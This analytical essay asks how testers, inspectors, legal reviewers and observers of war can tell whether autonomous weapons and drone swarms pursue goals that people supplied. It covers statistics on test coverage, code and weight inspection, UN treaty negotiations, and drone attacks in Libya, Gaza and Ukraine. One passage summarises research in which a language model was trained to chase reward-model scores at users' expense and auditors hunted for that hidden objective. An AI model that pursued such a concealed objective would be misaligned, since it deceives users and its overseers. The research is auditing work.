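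The program's goal in CoinRun is also hard to classify as either supplied by people or set by the system. Nobody told the program to reach the end of the level, and the only reward was for something else. Yet the program didn't change its goal during the game. Training had given it a goal that its developers did not intend, and it pursued this goal from the first test. An observer who saw a weapon pursue the wrong result could not tell from that alone whether its goal had changed in service or had been wrong from the start. Repeating the same test at intervals would help, because a frozen system should respond the same way each time if its stored data are reset.

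### What work in 2025 and 2026 added

These older results are mostly about identifying a system's goal. More recent work shows that people who know the goal may still be unable to predict the system's choices. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI that chooses between two treatments, with the goal of getting the best average result for patients. In the cases observed so far, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a particular level.

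The AI's choice depends on what it has learned about how blood pressure affects the treatments. According to one model that fits all the observations, A would work for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%, so the AI would stay with B. According to another model that fits them equally well, A would work for 80% and B for 40%, so the AI would switch to A. Observers who have seen only the AI's earlier behaviour can't tell which model it uses.

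Bellot and colleagues also show when observers can rule out a choice. They are more likely to be able to do so if the new condition was already common in the cases they observed. The system must also be competent and choose what it expects to work best. This is a reason to test weapons in the conditions where people will use them. If a desert trial included only a few minutes of rain, observers may learn very little from it about what the weapon would do in a wet forest, even if everyone agrees on its goal.

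Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way to a goal square in simulated mazes. It did equally well when they rotated or reflected a maze, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the maze's particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal.

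The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Perhaps keys had become a minor goal, or perhaps the key distracted the model because keys usually matter in games. The model's accuracy also fell in larger and more complicated mazes, but the task may have been too hard there, so failure doesn't show that the model had stopped pursuing the goal.

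Arghal and colleagues also looked at the model's internal activity. They trained other programs to read information from it, and recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, along with some of the moves the model was about to make. Its actions were broadly consistent with this map. A model may go the wrong way because its internal map is wrong or because it has the wrong goal, and its behaviour alone may not show which. But the maze was small and completely visible, and the aims of a system that plans military operations are unlikely to be as easy to read.

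*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, even by looking inside a system, because behavioural tests depend on how researchers define goals and agents, and internal tests depend on how they interpret what they find. This is a good reason to distrust any single score, but it doesn't make the tests worthless. Once researchers have specified a goal and a set of conditions, if the coin appears in the middle of the level and the program runs past it, that is evidence that the program was not pursuing the coin, whatever one thinks goals are.

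### How much 300 successful trials prove

Testers usually want to know how often a system will do something it shouldn't. Suppose a drone stays within its assigned area in all 300 independent trials. Testers can then say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%, because a drone that left the area in 1% of trials would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% chance of completing all 300 without a failure.

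If a weapon completes *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. For a drone that armies might launch thousands of times, a failure rate of 1% could mean dozens of failures.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred flights over the same field on a calm afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300 independent ones. The result no longer strictly applies if the drone has kept learning since the trials.

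A swarm can get into many more situations than a single drone, and so needs more testing. If each of ten drones can be in ten states, the swarm has 10¹⁰ (ten billion) joint states, and checking a thousand of them every second would take nearly four months. The number would fall to 92,378, which a computer could check quickly, if the drones were identical and it didn't matter which drone was in which state. It usually does matter, because the drones are in different places, and a real drone has far more than ten states. A swarm's behaviour also depends on the order of events, so testing every joint state once would not be enough.

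### Current methods for testing weapons and swarms

Engineers combine several methods because they can't test everything. They usually start with computer simulations, which can run thousands of missions overnight with different weather, terrain and equipment failures. Next they connect the real flight computers to a simulated environment, and finally they fly real drones on a test range, sometimes alongside simulated ones that make the swarm larger. Running thirty thousand trials is practical in a simulator, but this only measures the failure rate under simulation. Range flights help engineers check whether the simulator is accurate.

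Testers can choose missions that together cover every pair of conditions instead of every possible combination. Ten conditions, such as wind, light and radio quality, with three levels each, give 59,049 combinations, but about fifteen well-chosen missions can include every pair of levels. These missions would reveal a failure that happens whenever strong wind coincides with a poor radio signal, but they may miss one that also requires darkness.

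Testers can also have a program search for failures by making small changes to a mission until something goes wrong. This often finds failures much faster than choosing missions at random. However, the results don't show how common the failures are, because the program was looking for them.

Engineers have to test a swarm as a whole. They switch off a drone mid-mission, delay its messages or make it send a false report, and then see how the others respond. Cutting radio contact would reveal the survey drones' duplicated flight to area B. Testing with a working radio, or testing each drone separately, would not.

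When the rules are fixed and available, engineers can sometimes prove that a model of the swarm never enters a forbidden state. Such proofs can cover far more states than any set of trials, but they apply to the real swarm only if the model is accurate. Engineers can also add a separate, simpler program that stops a drone from leaving a permitted area, whatever commands its main software sends. They can then focus on testing this program, without knowing whether the swarm is an agent or what it is pursuing.

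A system may also behave differently in tests than in use. Even if it doesn't, a goal that nobody assigned is particularly hard to test for, because the testers have to think of it first. They can put lorries on the range and check whether a swarm meant to hunt radars attacks the lorries instead. But if its unassigned goal concerns something that isn't on the range, even thousands of successful trials may not reveal it.

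## What design documents, code and legal reviews can show

Testers can miss a goal they never thought of, but an inspector with full access to a weapon's files can look for it without waiting for the weapon to act on it, by reading what the buyer asked for, what the programmers wrote and what anyone has changed since. These files are usually much better evidence of who supplied a goal than test runs are. They are less helpful when a trained network produces the weapon's behaviour.

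### What each file can establish

Suppose an inspector obtains every file behind the radar-hunting swarm, and that the files are genuine and complete.

| Source | Are the target criteria fixed? | Is online learning off? | Who supplied the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Only whether the buyer wanted them fixed | Only whether the buyer wanted it off | Usually the best evidence, with names and dates |
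| Source code | Yes, if no routine can alter them in flight | Yes, if no routine can alter the policy | Any goal written into the program, but not who ordered it |
| Target profile file | Only what they are at the time of inspection | No | Who loaded the profile, if the file is signed |
| Training objective and data | No | No | What the developers rewarded, but not what the network learned |
| Learned weights | Only by comparing copies over time | Only by comparing copies over time | Rarely |
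| Update logs | Any recorded changes | Any recorded changes | Who authorised each recorded change |

Armies write requirements when they buy a weapon. They also carry out legal reviews and specify how people and the machine will interact at that stage, according to the notice for a research briefing listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). A signed requirement to destroy radars with a particular signature is good evidence that people supplied that goal, but it is not good evidence that the contractor built what they asked for.

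To find out whether the signature is fixed, the inspector searches the source code for every instruction that can overwrite it. If only the crew's loading tool can overwrite it, the swarm can't change its own criteria. But a drone runs a compiled version of the source code, so the inspector also has to compile the code and check that the result matches the program on the drone. The inspector can do this easily by comparing the cryptographic hashes of the two files. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash.

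Hashing the weights before and after a mission shows whether they have changed, but a network can still learn when the hashes match. Jane Wang and colleagues showed in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016) that a network with frozen weights and a fixed policy can get better at a new task by using its memory of recent attempts. An inspector therefore also needs to know what the memory can hold and whether the crew wipes it between missions.

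### A rule people can read and one they can't

The survey drones' auction takes only a few lines of code. An inspector can see that the program calculates its bids from distance and a fixed speed, and can predict before any flight that the drones will misjudge a headwind. The inspector can also see that the operator supplies the list of areas and that no instruction in the program replaces it.

A second team might train networks for the same job. The documents would specify the training score exactly, but the networks might not have learned to pursue it, just as the CoinRun program did not learn to pursue the coin.

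The training data is more useful than the score because it can show which goals the training failed to separate. If every practice flood was in a valley, the inspector has reason to suspect that the networks learned to look for low ground rather than floods. The inspector can then test this with a flooded hillside in the simulator, which nobody might have thought to try without the data.

In *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, the engineer Tom Keeley proposes a process for auditing and tracing a system's internal algorithms, for purposes that include testing and accountability. Such tracing is straightforward for the auction, where each bid follows from a flight time. But an auditor can trace every multiplication in a trained network without learning why a drone turned north.

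### How far researchers can read goals from weights

Interpretability researchers try to close this gap by studying a network's weights and internal activity. Some of the clearest results concern plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Nobody had programmed the network to plan. The researchers trained simple programs to read from its activity the routes along which it was going to push the boxes. By changing the activity to represent a different route, they could steer the network onto that route, so it was evidently using these plans.

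In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to give whatever answers it predicted would score highly with reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even when those answers were worse for users. Four teams then examined the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

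This is a good reason to let inspectors do more than run tests. But the successful teams relied partly on searching the training data, which a manufacturer could withhold or edit. The researchers had also planted the objective, so they could tell when a team had found it. A weapons inspector who found no such objective would not know whether the system had none or the search had missed it.

Even with full access, researchers understand only part of what a large model does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how one of Anthropic's models produced its answers, and found that it chose a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it. They judged that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The 2026 maze study by Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map and some upcoming moves, but the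 maze was small and the goal was known.

Researchers can therefore sometimes recover a plan, and occasionally a goal, from a network, but they have no reliable way to list all the goals of an unfamiliar one. If they found an unexpected goal in a weapon's frozen weights, the requirements would help explain it. A goal that matched no requirement and was already in the weights at launch would have come from training, so the weapon could not have adopted it in service.

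### Who has to review a weapon

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. They don't have to foresee every misuse, since a soldier can use even a rifle unlawfully. Singapore's delegate made a similar point in the UN talks, saying the law's standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to a transcript from the organisation.

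Whether a state has joined the Protocol is a poor guide to whether anyone has examined its weapons. The Protocol binds more than 170 states, but not the US, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran or Turkey. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Ukraine's delegate told the United Nations meeting that some states outside the Protocol have developed effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

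A legal review is an opinion about a weapon's use and effects, so reviewers can approve or reject the swarm without deciding whether it is an agent. They do need to know what the swarm will attack and how reliably it tells a military radar from a civilian one, so they have reason to ask for the test results, the profile and the learning settings, and to withhold approval if the manufacturer can't provide them.

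### The US procedure

The US has reviewed the legality of new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds a separate senior review for many autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development begins. There is a second review before the military fields it, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research.

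These officials check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, such as supervised guns that defend crewed ships against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for urgent military need. A radar-hunting swarm that works without supervision would normally need the senior review.

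The directive's testing requirements come closest to distinguishing fixed rules from changing ones. Developers have to test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who tries to interfere. The directive allows a weapon to learn, but if machine learning or anything else later changes the system's operating state, it has to go through testing again. Retesting is manageable if engineers install an update every few months, but it is hard to see how anyone could retest a swarm that changes its rules several times during a single flight.

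### Whether fielding a learning weapon is unlawful

A weapon that keeps learning after its legal review will differ somewhat from the one the reviewers approved. Lundgren and Wood conclude that deploying a system that can change its own programming would be "fundamentally illegal" for two reasons. First, under Article 36, nobody could ensure that its use would not be prohibited in some or all circumstances. Second, because it might be unpredictable, it would break Article 51 of the same Protocol, which forbids attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.

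The first reason overstates what Article 36 requires. States must *determine* whether some uses of a weapon would be unlawful, and almost every weapon has some unlawful uses. A state can approve a weapon for use at sea and forbid its use in towns. But if the weapon can change so much that reviewers can't determine anything useful about it, the state has failed in its duty.

The second reason is stronger, but it also depends on the limits of the learning. The ICRC's delegate told the United Nations meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. If the effects stay within limits that the reviewers have examined, learning alone would not make the attack indiscriminate.

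For example, the swarm might score each signal from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the stored signature, and attack if the score reaches a cutoff. Engineers let the swarm adjust the cutoff in flight, but only between 0.90 and 0.97. Any signal that passes at a higher cutoff would also pass at 0.90, so reviewers who examine the swarm at 0.90 have covered every signal it could accept, even though it learns online.

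This works because the reviewers can identify the worst case. They would have no single setting to examine if the swarm could instead adjust every weight in its recognition network by up to 1%. That bound seems just as tight, but thousands of small changes might together make the network accept an ambulance.

Designers could avoid this by allowing the learning network only to veto attacks. A separate frozen program would have to approve each target first, so the swarm could never attack anything that program rejected. But the swarm might still learn to attack radars when their crews changed over, because more of its drones survived then. If civilian buses passed the radars at that hour, the targets would be the same but the expected harm to civilians would be greater. The designers would therefore also have to limit when and where the swarm could attack.

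Repeated review is the other possible answer. The swarm records its encounters, engineers retrain it at home, and reviewers examine the new version before anyone installs it. This fits the law well, but the swarm no longer learns online, because its policy stays fixed during each mission. If the policy changed every night and each review took three months, a version would be about ninety nights old by the time reviewers finished with it.

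Frequent small updates can also add up to a large change that no one reviews. Suppose a state reviews only changes of more than 0.02 in the cutoff, and engineers lower it by 0.01 every month. After ten months it has fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 without a review. The state can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version it reviewed, which would trigger a review in the third month.

Lundgren and Wood are therefore probably right about a weapon that can rewrite its targeting rules without known limits. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim more cautiously that systems that learn in real time "almost certainly" can't undergo the necessary testing. This claim is about what engineers can do, and it doesn't hold for the swarm with the adjustable cutoff.

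### The UN provisions on testing and understanding

Taddeo and Blanchard record that in 2019 the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems included predictability, reliability and explainability in its list of potential characteristics, alongside the "ability to redefine or modify objectives or goals". In its December 2025 draft, the group asked states to test their weapons, including in realistic simulations, so that people would understand what the weapons could and could not do. It also asked states to review modifications that significantly affected targeting or the weapon's expected effects.

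That draft had no requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable or traceable. At the online consultation in January, some participants asked the chair to restore earlier wording on all three, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By July the chair's draft included them, along with explainability.

In its August working paper, the ICRC urged states to keep all four requirements, mainly because they would put into practice the same draft's prohibition on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. It also wanted testing in "realistic and variable" environments, because it thought human control means little if people don't know how the weapon will behave.

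The four words can easily blur together. A speaker from Nottingham University offered the United Nations meeting definitions that separate them:

- *Traceability* means recording and keeping a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them.
- *Reliability* is the probability that it functions correctly.
- *Predictability* means being able to anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions.
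- *Explainability* means being able to understand that behaviour.

A frozen network that always mistakes a certain hay cart for a vehicle could be traceable and, once testers had noticed the mistake, predictable. It would not be reliable around hay carts, and its makers still might not be able to explain it. Of the four requirements, explainability comes closest to requiring an account of what a weapon is pursuing. It was also the only one the chair left out of the draft of 3 September, an omission that Chile, Peru, Pakistan and Austria regretted.

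Some states objected to the other three too. The US and Israel wanted to delete the whole provision, though the US was willing to work on the wording. Israel objected particularly to "traceable", because it was unclear what standard the word set. Turkey said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for learning systems and asked for a qualifier such as "adequately". Pakistan accepted that nobody could achieve absolute predictability, but did not see how states could ensure accountability without traceability.

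Britain had told the United Nations meeting earlier that week that "traceable", in technical usage, means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Britain said the term does not generally mean tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. An inspector would need records for that reconstruction to find out where a goal came from.

States also disagreed about the provision on reviewing modifications. Russia considered it redundant, and the US could not accept it as drafted. Britain supported such reviews but preferred "material" to "substantial" because it is more familiar to legal reviewers. It added that reviewers should assess how a modification affects the lawful use of the whole weapon. For example, a new battery is lawful in itself, but it might let a swarm search for six hours when reviewers had approved only one hour.

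According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch presented the adopted report and described measures for various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. A state could meet that requirement for the frozen swarm by testing it thoroughly, without working out what its network had learned to pursue.

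### Secrecy and invisible updates

The discussion so far has assumed an inspector with full access, which a rival state is very unlikely to get. From the radar signature alone, an enemy would learn which of its radars the swarm can recognise and which to alter. It might also learn from the source code how to jam the drones or take control of them.

The December draft encouraged states to share their legal review practices, but only voluntarily and "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrets. Britain thought even this limited exchange could build international confidence in how states conduct reviews. On the day the group adopted its report, Turkey stated for the United Nations record that it did not read the report as obliging states to disclose source code, training data or proprietary technology. No treaty gives inspectors a right of access.

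Inspectors can count missiles and measure their launch tubes, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for an operator's approval, because that may depend on one line in a settings file. Lundgren and Wood give the example of armed drones on a reconnaissance mission whose human overseers switch them to "reconnaissance and strike" mode after they find enemy positions. An update sent by radio could switch a whole fleet the same way overnight and switch it back before an inspection.

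Software updates complicate the UN characterisation, which depends on what a system is capable of. If that includes anything an update could add, nearly every armed drone with a camera and a computer might qualify. If it includes only what the installed software can do, an update can move a drone into or out of the category without any visible change. An inspector could hash the installed software and compare the result with the hash of an agreed version, but this would prove only what was on that drone that day.

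### Sealed records of human control

In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to verify human control without disclosing secrets. Their paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, suggests that inspectors verify what people did in each attack, so that they don't have to understand the weapon's software.

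Whenever an operator ordered an attack, the equipment would record what the operator saw, the command and the time. The state would keep this record under seal and submit a hash of it, which would not reveal the contents. If another state later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, inspectors could ask to see the record for that one attack and calculate the hash again. If the two hashes matched, they would know that nobody had altered the record since the state submitted the original hash.

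Matching hashes can't show that the record was genuine to begin with. A state could stage a video of an operator pressing a button and hash that. Tamper-resistant recorders would make this harder, particularly if the state had to submit each hash within minutes, before it knew which attacks anyone would challenge. A state could also leave out an attack. Inspectors would notice only if they had other evidence of the attack and could attribute it to that state, which is difficult when both sides use similar drones.

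Even complete and accurate records would cover only the attacks that took place. Five hundred attacks under human control don't show that the weapon has no mode in which it attacks by itself, so the records can't establish whether it fits a characterisation based on capability.

The records might show how well a human controlled the attack. An operator who approved it 1.5 seconds after the target appeared on the screen can hardly have checked whether the target was a military radar, while one who had watched it for ten minutes at least had time to check. These timings would not show whether the software that proposed the target was following a stored signature or had learned to pursue something else.

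## What conduct in war can show

In a war, outsiders don't get an army's logs or sealed records of its attacks. They have to rely on videos, witnesses, radio monitoring, wreckage and what the two sides choose to say.

### Five explanations for one attack

Suppose a drone flies along a road, turns and dives into a lorry. A pilot may have steered it through its camera, or it may have followed a stored route to a spot where the lorry happened to be. Someone may have locked it onto the lorry, after which it homed in by itself. It may have compared several vehicles with a target profile and attacked one that matched, or it may have been pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

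| Observation | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails before the target comes into view | A pilot at that moment, or a lock made through the camera | A stored route, a profile, an end of its own |
| The drone changes target in flight | A stored route to a single point | A pilot, homing that slipped to another object, a profile, an end of its own |
| Several drones arrive together | Nothing | All five |
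| The wreckage has no antenna and no control cable | A pilot | A stored route, a lock made before launch, a profile, an end of its own |
| The wreckage has no computer able to recognise objects | A profile based on images | A pilot, a stored route, simple homing |
| Complete and genuine logs | Usually all but one of the first four | An end of its own, if a trained network picked the target |

Coordinated arrival is weak evidence of autonomy, because launch timing alone can produce it. If two drones fly at 100 km/h from sites 20 and 30 km away from a bridge, they need 12 and 18 minutes to reach it. If the crew of the more distant drone launches it six minutes before the other, the two arrive together, even though neither has any information about the other.

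A change of target is also weaker evidence than it seems. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the homing system on the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. After an operator locks onto a target, the drone follows a moving object that contrasts with its background, without classifying it. If a darker lorry overtook the one the operator had chosen, the drone might follow the wrong lorry, and a witness might think it had chosen a new target.

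### Jamming as an experiment

Armies use jamming every day to cut the links to each other's drones. A drone that flies on without its link and hits something has no operator at that moment.

What this shows depends on when the link failed. At 25 metres a second, a drone that locks onto a lorry from 1 km away takes 40 seconds to reach it. If jamming cuts the link ten seconds before impact, a person had already chosen the lorry. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that armies in Ukraine had until then used machine vision at scale only to steer drones to targets a person had chosen. If the link failed five minutes before impact, the drone was 7.5 km away, and no pilot could have picked out the lorry through its camera. The drone might have been flying to a point on a map, but if it also turned to follow the lorry, its software must have found the lorry.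 On the functional view, that makes the drone an autonomous weapon.

Jamming cuts off the operator but leaves whatever people loaded before launch. Armies want drones that can hunt radars through heavy jamming because jamming is so common. A drone that does this is doing what its designers intended, so its persistence is not evidence that it set the goal itself.

Observers also have to check that the jamming worked. The drone may be using a frequency that the jammer doesn't cover, a mobile phone network, or a trailing fibre-optic cable. Radio silence is a better sign that no pilot is steering the drone, because a pilot who steers by camera needs it to send back video. But a cable-guided drone is silent too, and a silent drone with an antenna could still receive a short order to attack. The known cases of jammed drones are also a biased sample, because investigators are more likely to hear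 about a drone that hit a filling station than about those that came down in fields.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim that a weapon hunted people by itself concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The claim comes from a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the panel's text alongside press coverage. The panel described an offensive a year earlier, in which forces of Libya's UN-backed government drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or" by lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the Kargu-2. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

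The "or" leaves open which kind of aircraft attacked whom. The panel said what the weapons were programmed to do without a link, but it did not state that any particular attack took place without one. The jamming the panel mentions came from the government's side, which was using the Kargu-2, so the passage gives no reason to think the Kargu-2 had lost its link.

The panel also did not clearly report that the Kargu-2 killed anyone. Its phrase "suffered significant casualties" seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, though an article in The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints, took it to mean casualties among his forces from the drone attacks. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies, pointed out that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to one weapon. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel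 had heavily implied that machine learning selected the targets, but he accepted that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

The weapon's manufacturer, STM, advertised on-board machine-learning algorithms that could respond to targets such as vehicles and people. After the panel's report became news, STM's chief executive denied that the drone attacked autonomously. According to EurAsian Times, he said an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike. These statements are compatible if the drone recognises objects and a person approves the attack, or if it has both a supervised and an unsupervised mode.

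A Turkish official, Demir, also denied the claim. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that the Turkish Armed Forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. His statement would not settle the matter if Libyan crews launched the drones. A flight log or radio recording from one of the attacks might settle it, but none is public. Even if the strongest version of the claim is true, the Kargu-2 compared camera images with a profile that people had given it, much as radar-hunting munitions had compared radar signals with stored profiles for decades.

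### Gaza in 2021

Two months after the panel's report, Israel used groups of drones during eleven days of fighting in Gaza. Fox News repeated a New Scientist report that a swarm had located and attacked Hamas targets, perhaps the first use of a drone swarm in combat. OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, went further, describing the swarms as fully autonomous, with no human intervention after launch.

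More detailed accounts don't support this. The Times of Israel, in a report reproduced by UAS Vision, said that each quadcopter watched its own patch of ground, and that when a rocket or mortar was launched from one of the patches, other aircraft or ground units attacked the source. According to Defense Update, one company of paratroopers carried out more than 30 missions in which drones found and designated targets, and the company's command post assessed the targets before the strikes. A fully autonomous swarm would have left out that assessment.

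Defense Update reports that the drones carried out some of the strikes as well as the searching, so the two accounts differ about who attacked. Neither explains how the drones came to watch different patches. They might have divided the area by an auction, or a soldier might have drawn the patches on a tablet. The public evidence therefore shows groups of drones in combat, but not how far they coordinated themselves.

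### Ukraine's strikes on Russian airfields

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small drones from lorries parked near several Russian airbases and hit bombers on the ground. President Volodymyr Zelensky said 117 drones took part, each with its own pilot. The SBU said some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route to a designated target.

If that is right, the operation combined piloting, stored routes and some form of automatic homing. People had chosen the target airbases and aircraft months in advance. A drone that finished the attack without a pilot needed a route and perhaps a way to recognise a bomber, but no goal beyond the one it had at launch.

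The SBU released video from the drones' cameras, but a drone that blows itself up leaves video only if it transmits it first. The clips therefore come from drones with working links and provide little evidence about those that lost contact, which may have completed their attacks without a pilot.

### Ukrainian groups and "Terminator mode"

Ukraine's more routine use of coordinated drones is easier to interpret. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software from a company called Swarmer that lets a small group of drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when. One officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times. By his account, a person chooses the target, so the drones have some freedom only in how they attack it. According to Firstpost, Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, did not consider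 this a full swarm but thought even limited coordination was a milestone.

A stronger claim became public on 10 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, in which ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets using onboard AI and attacked without human approval. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who told New Scientist that the drones flew 3 to 5 km over about ten minutes before entering what he called "Terminator mode".

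Kokhanovskyy wasn't at the test, and nobody recorded the attacks. Afterwards the unit inspected the area with piloted drones and found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck. It concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. That is plausible, but other weapons could have done the same damage on this heavily contested part of the front. Inspecting the area beforehand would have helped to exclude damage that was already there.

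Because the drones had no link, no pilot could choose their targets. The lack of a link also makes the case hard to prove, since there was no video or operator's log to show which targets the drones chose. Small Wars Journal notes that this could make violations of the law easier to deny. Ukraine has not confirmed the test.

If the story is accurate, the drones selected people and vehicles to attack, which is enough to meet the functional definition. But someone still chose the search area, the start time and the kinds of thing the AI model would look for.

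### The V2U

Russia's V2U is a propeller-driven loitering munition that first appeared in combat in February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence says the drone can search for and select targets by itself. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that examiners found an Nvidia computing module, a camera, a downward-pointing laser sensor, and a drive for storing terrain images inside it. They also found a mobile internet router with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which a pilot could fly the drone.

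The best-known V2U attack took place in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, reported that seven of the drones apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. The drones formed a circle and then dived. CSIS says they left a planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, and takes this as a sign that they made decisions as a group.

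A witness could have seen the circle, the dives and the damage, but could only have inferred that the drones "noticed" the vehicles or had been on their way somewhere else. Checking that inference would require knowing the planned mission. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, and only those recovered in October and November had none. So the seven drones in May probably had modems too, and pilots could have directed them.

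The drones' wings carried different colours, which may have helped them recognise one another by camera. Long War Journal suggested that they could also have communicated by mobile internet or Wi-Fi. CSIS favours coordination by sight but calls this interpretation "inferential". Such coordination would be something like flocking, and would explain how drones without modems fly in groups of six or seven and regroup when they lose one.

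Even if no pilot was involved, the choice of a market doesn't show that the drones had given themselves a new goal. The recognition software may have misapplied its target profile and mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones. Long War Journal also raises the possibility that programmers had deliberately included civilian vehicles in the profile, because both armies use them.

The drones found later without modems are better evidence of functional autonomy than the May attack, because a drone that cannot receive orders has no pilot, whatever it hits.

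### The filling station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case so far is an attack by Molniya drones on a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza reports the evidence that Ukrainian investigators gave The New York Times. The drones flew in a group of about six, and none was transmitting. The Molniyas that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They carried the same type of Nvidia module as the V2U. The data on one module was not encrypted, so examiners could see stored images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of target the system could recognise.

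These findings are much stronger evidence together than separately. The silence and the missing antennas are evidence against a pilot, and the stored images explain how the drone navigated. Based on the code, the drone was probably choosing among objects that matched a profile.

The public evidence is still incomplete. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Reporters photographed the modules, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the public has only the word of Ukrainian experts for what the code contains. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached its target. Its path therefore can't show which object it had selected. The investigators base their belief that it was looking for propane tanks on what they read in the software.

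Operators had set that filling station as the destination, and developers had trained the system to recognise propane tanks. People had therefore supplied the goal, and the software only had to find a tank when it got there. Paragraph 25 of the UN experts' report may not cover such an attack, because the tanks at one chosen filling station might count as a "specific group of targets" that humans have determined.

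### What wreckage can reveal

Missing parts are often stronger evidence than parts that are present. A drone with no antenna or cable can't have had a pilot, but an antenna doesn't show that a drone had one. Similarly, the lack of a powerful computer is strong evidence against onboard recognition. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised AI features for its Orion drone, but CSIS reports that Ukrainian specialists who took recovered Orions apart found none of the advanced computing that such features usually require.

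A powerful onboard computer is ambiguous evidence of autonomy. The Nvidia Jetson Orin module costs a few hundred dollars and is popular in civilian robotics. Investigators have found it in the V2U, in Molniyas, in a cruise missile and in newer versions of the Shahed attack drone. An analyst quoted by UNITED24 Media compared its role in the Shahed to a missile's seeker, which guides the weapon onto its target at the end of the flight. According to Tom's Hardware, the Ukrainian general Klochkov described a Shahed with the same module as a predator that identifies targets on its own. The module is powerful enough for either job.

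A weapon's software can narrow down the explanations for its behaviour. The V2U drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a publicly available neural network that finds objects in an image and assigns them to categories fixed during training. A list of such categories is effectively a target profile. If examiners also recovered the settings, they could see whether the drone needed approval before attacking. With the flight log, they could check which mode it was in.

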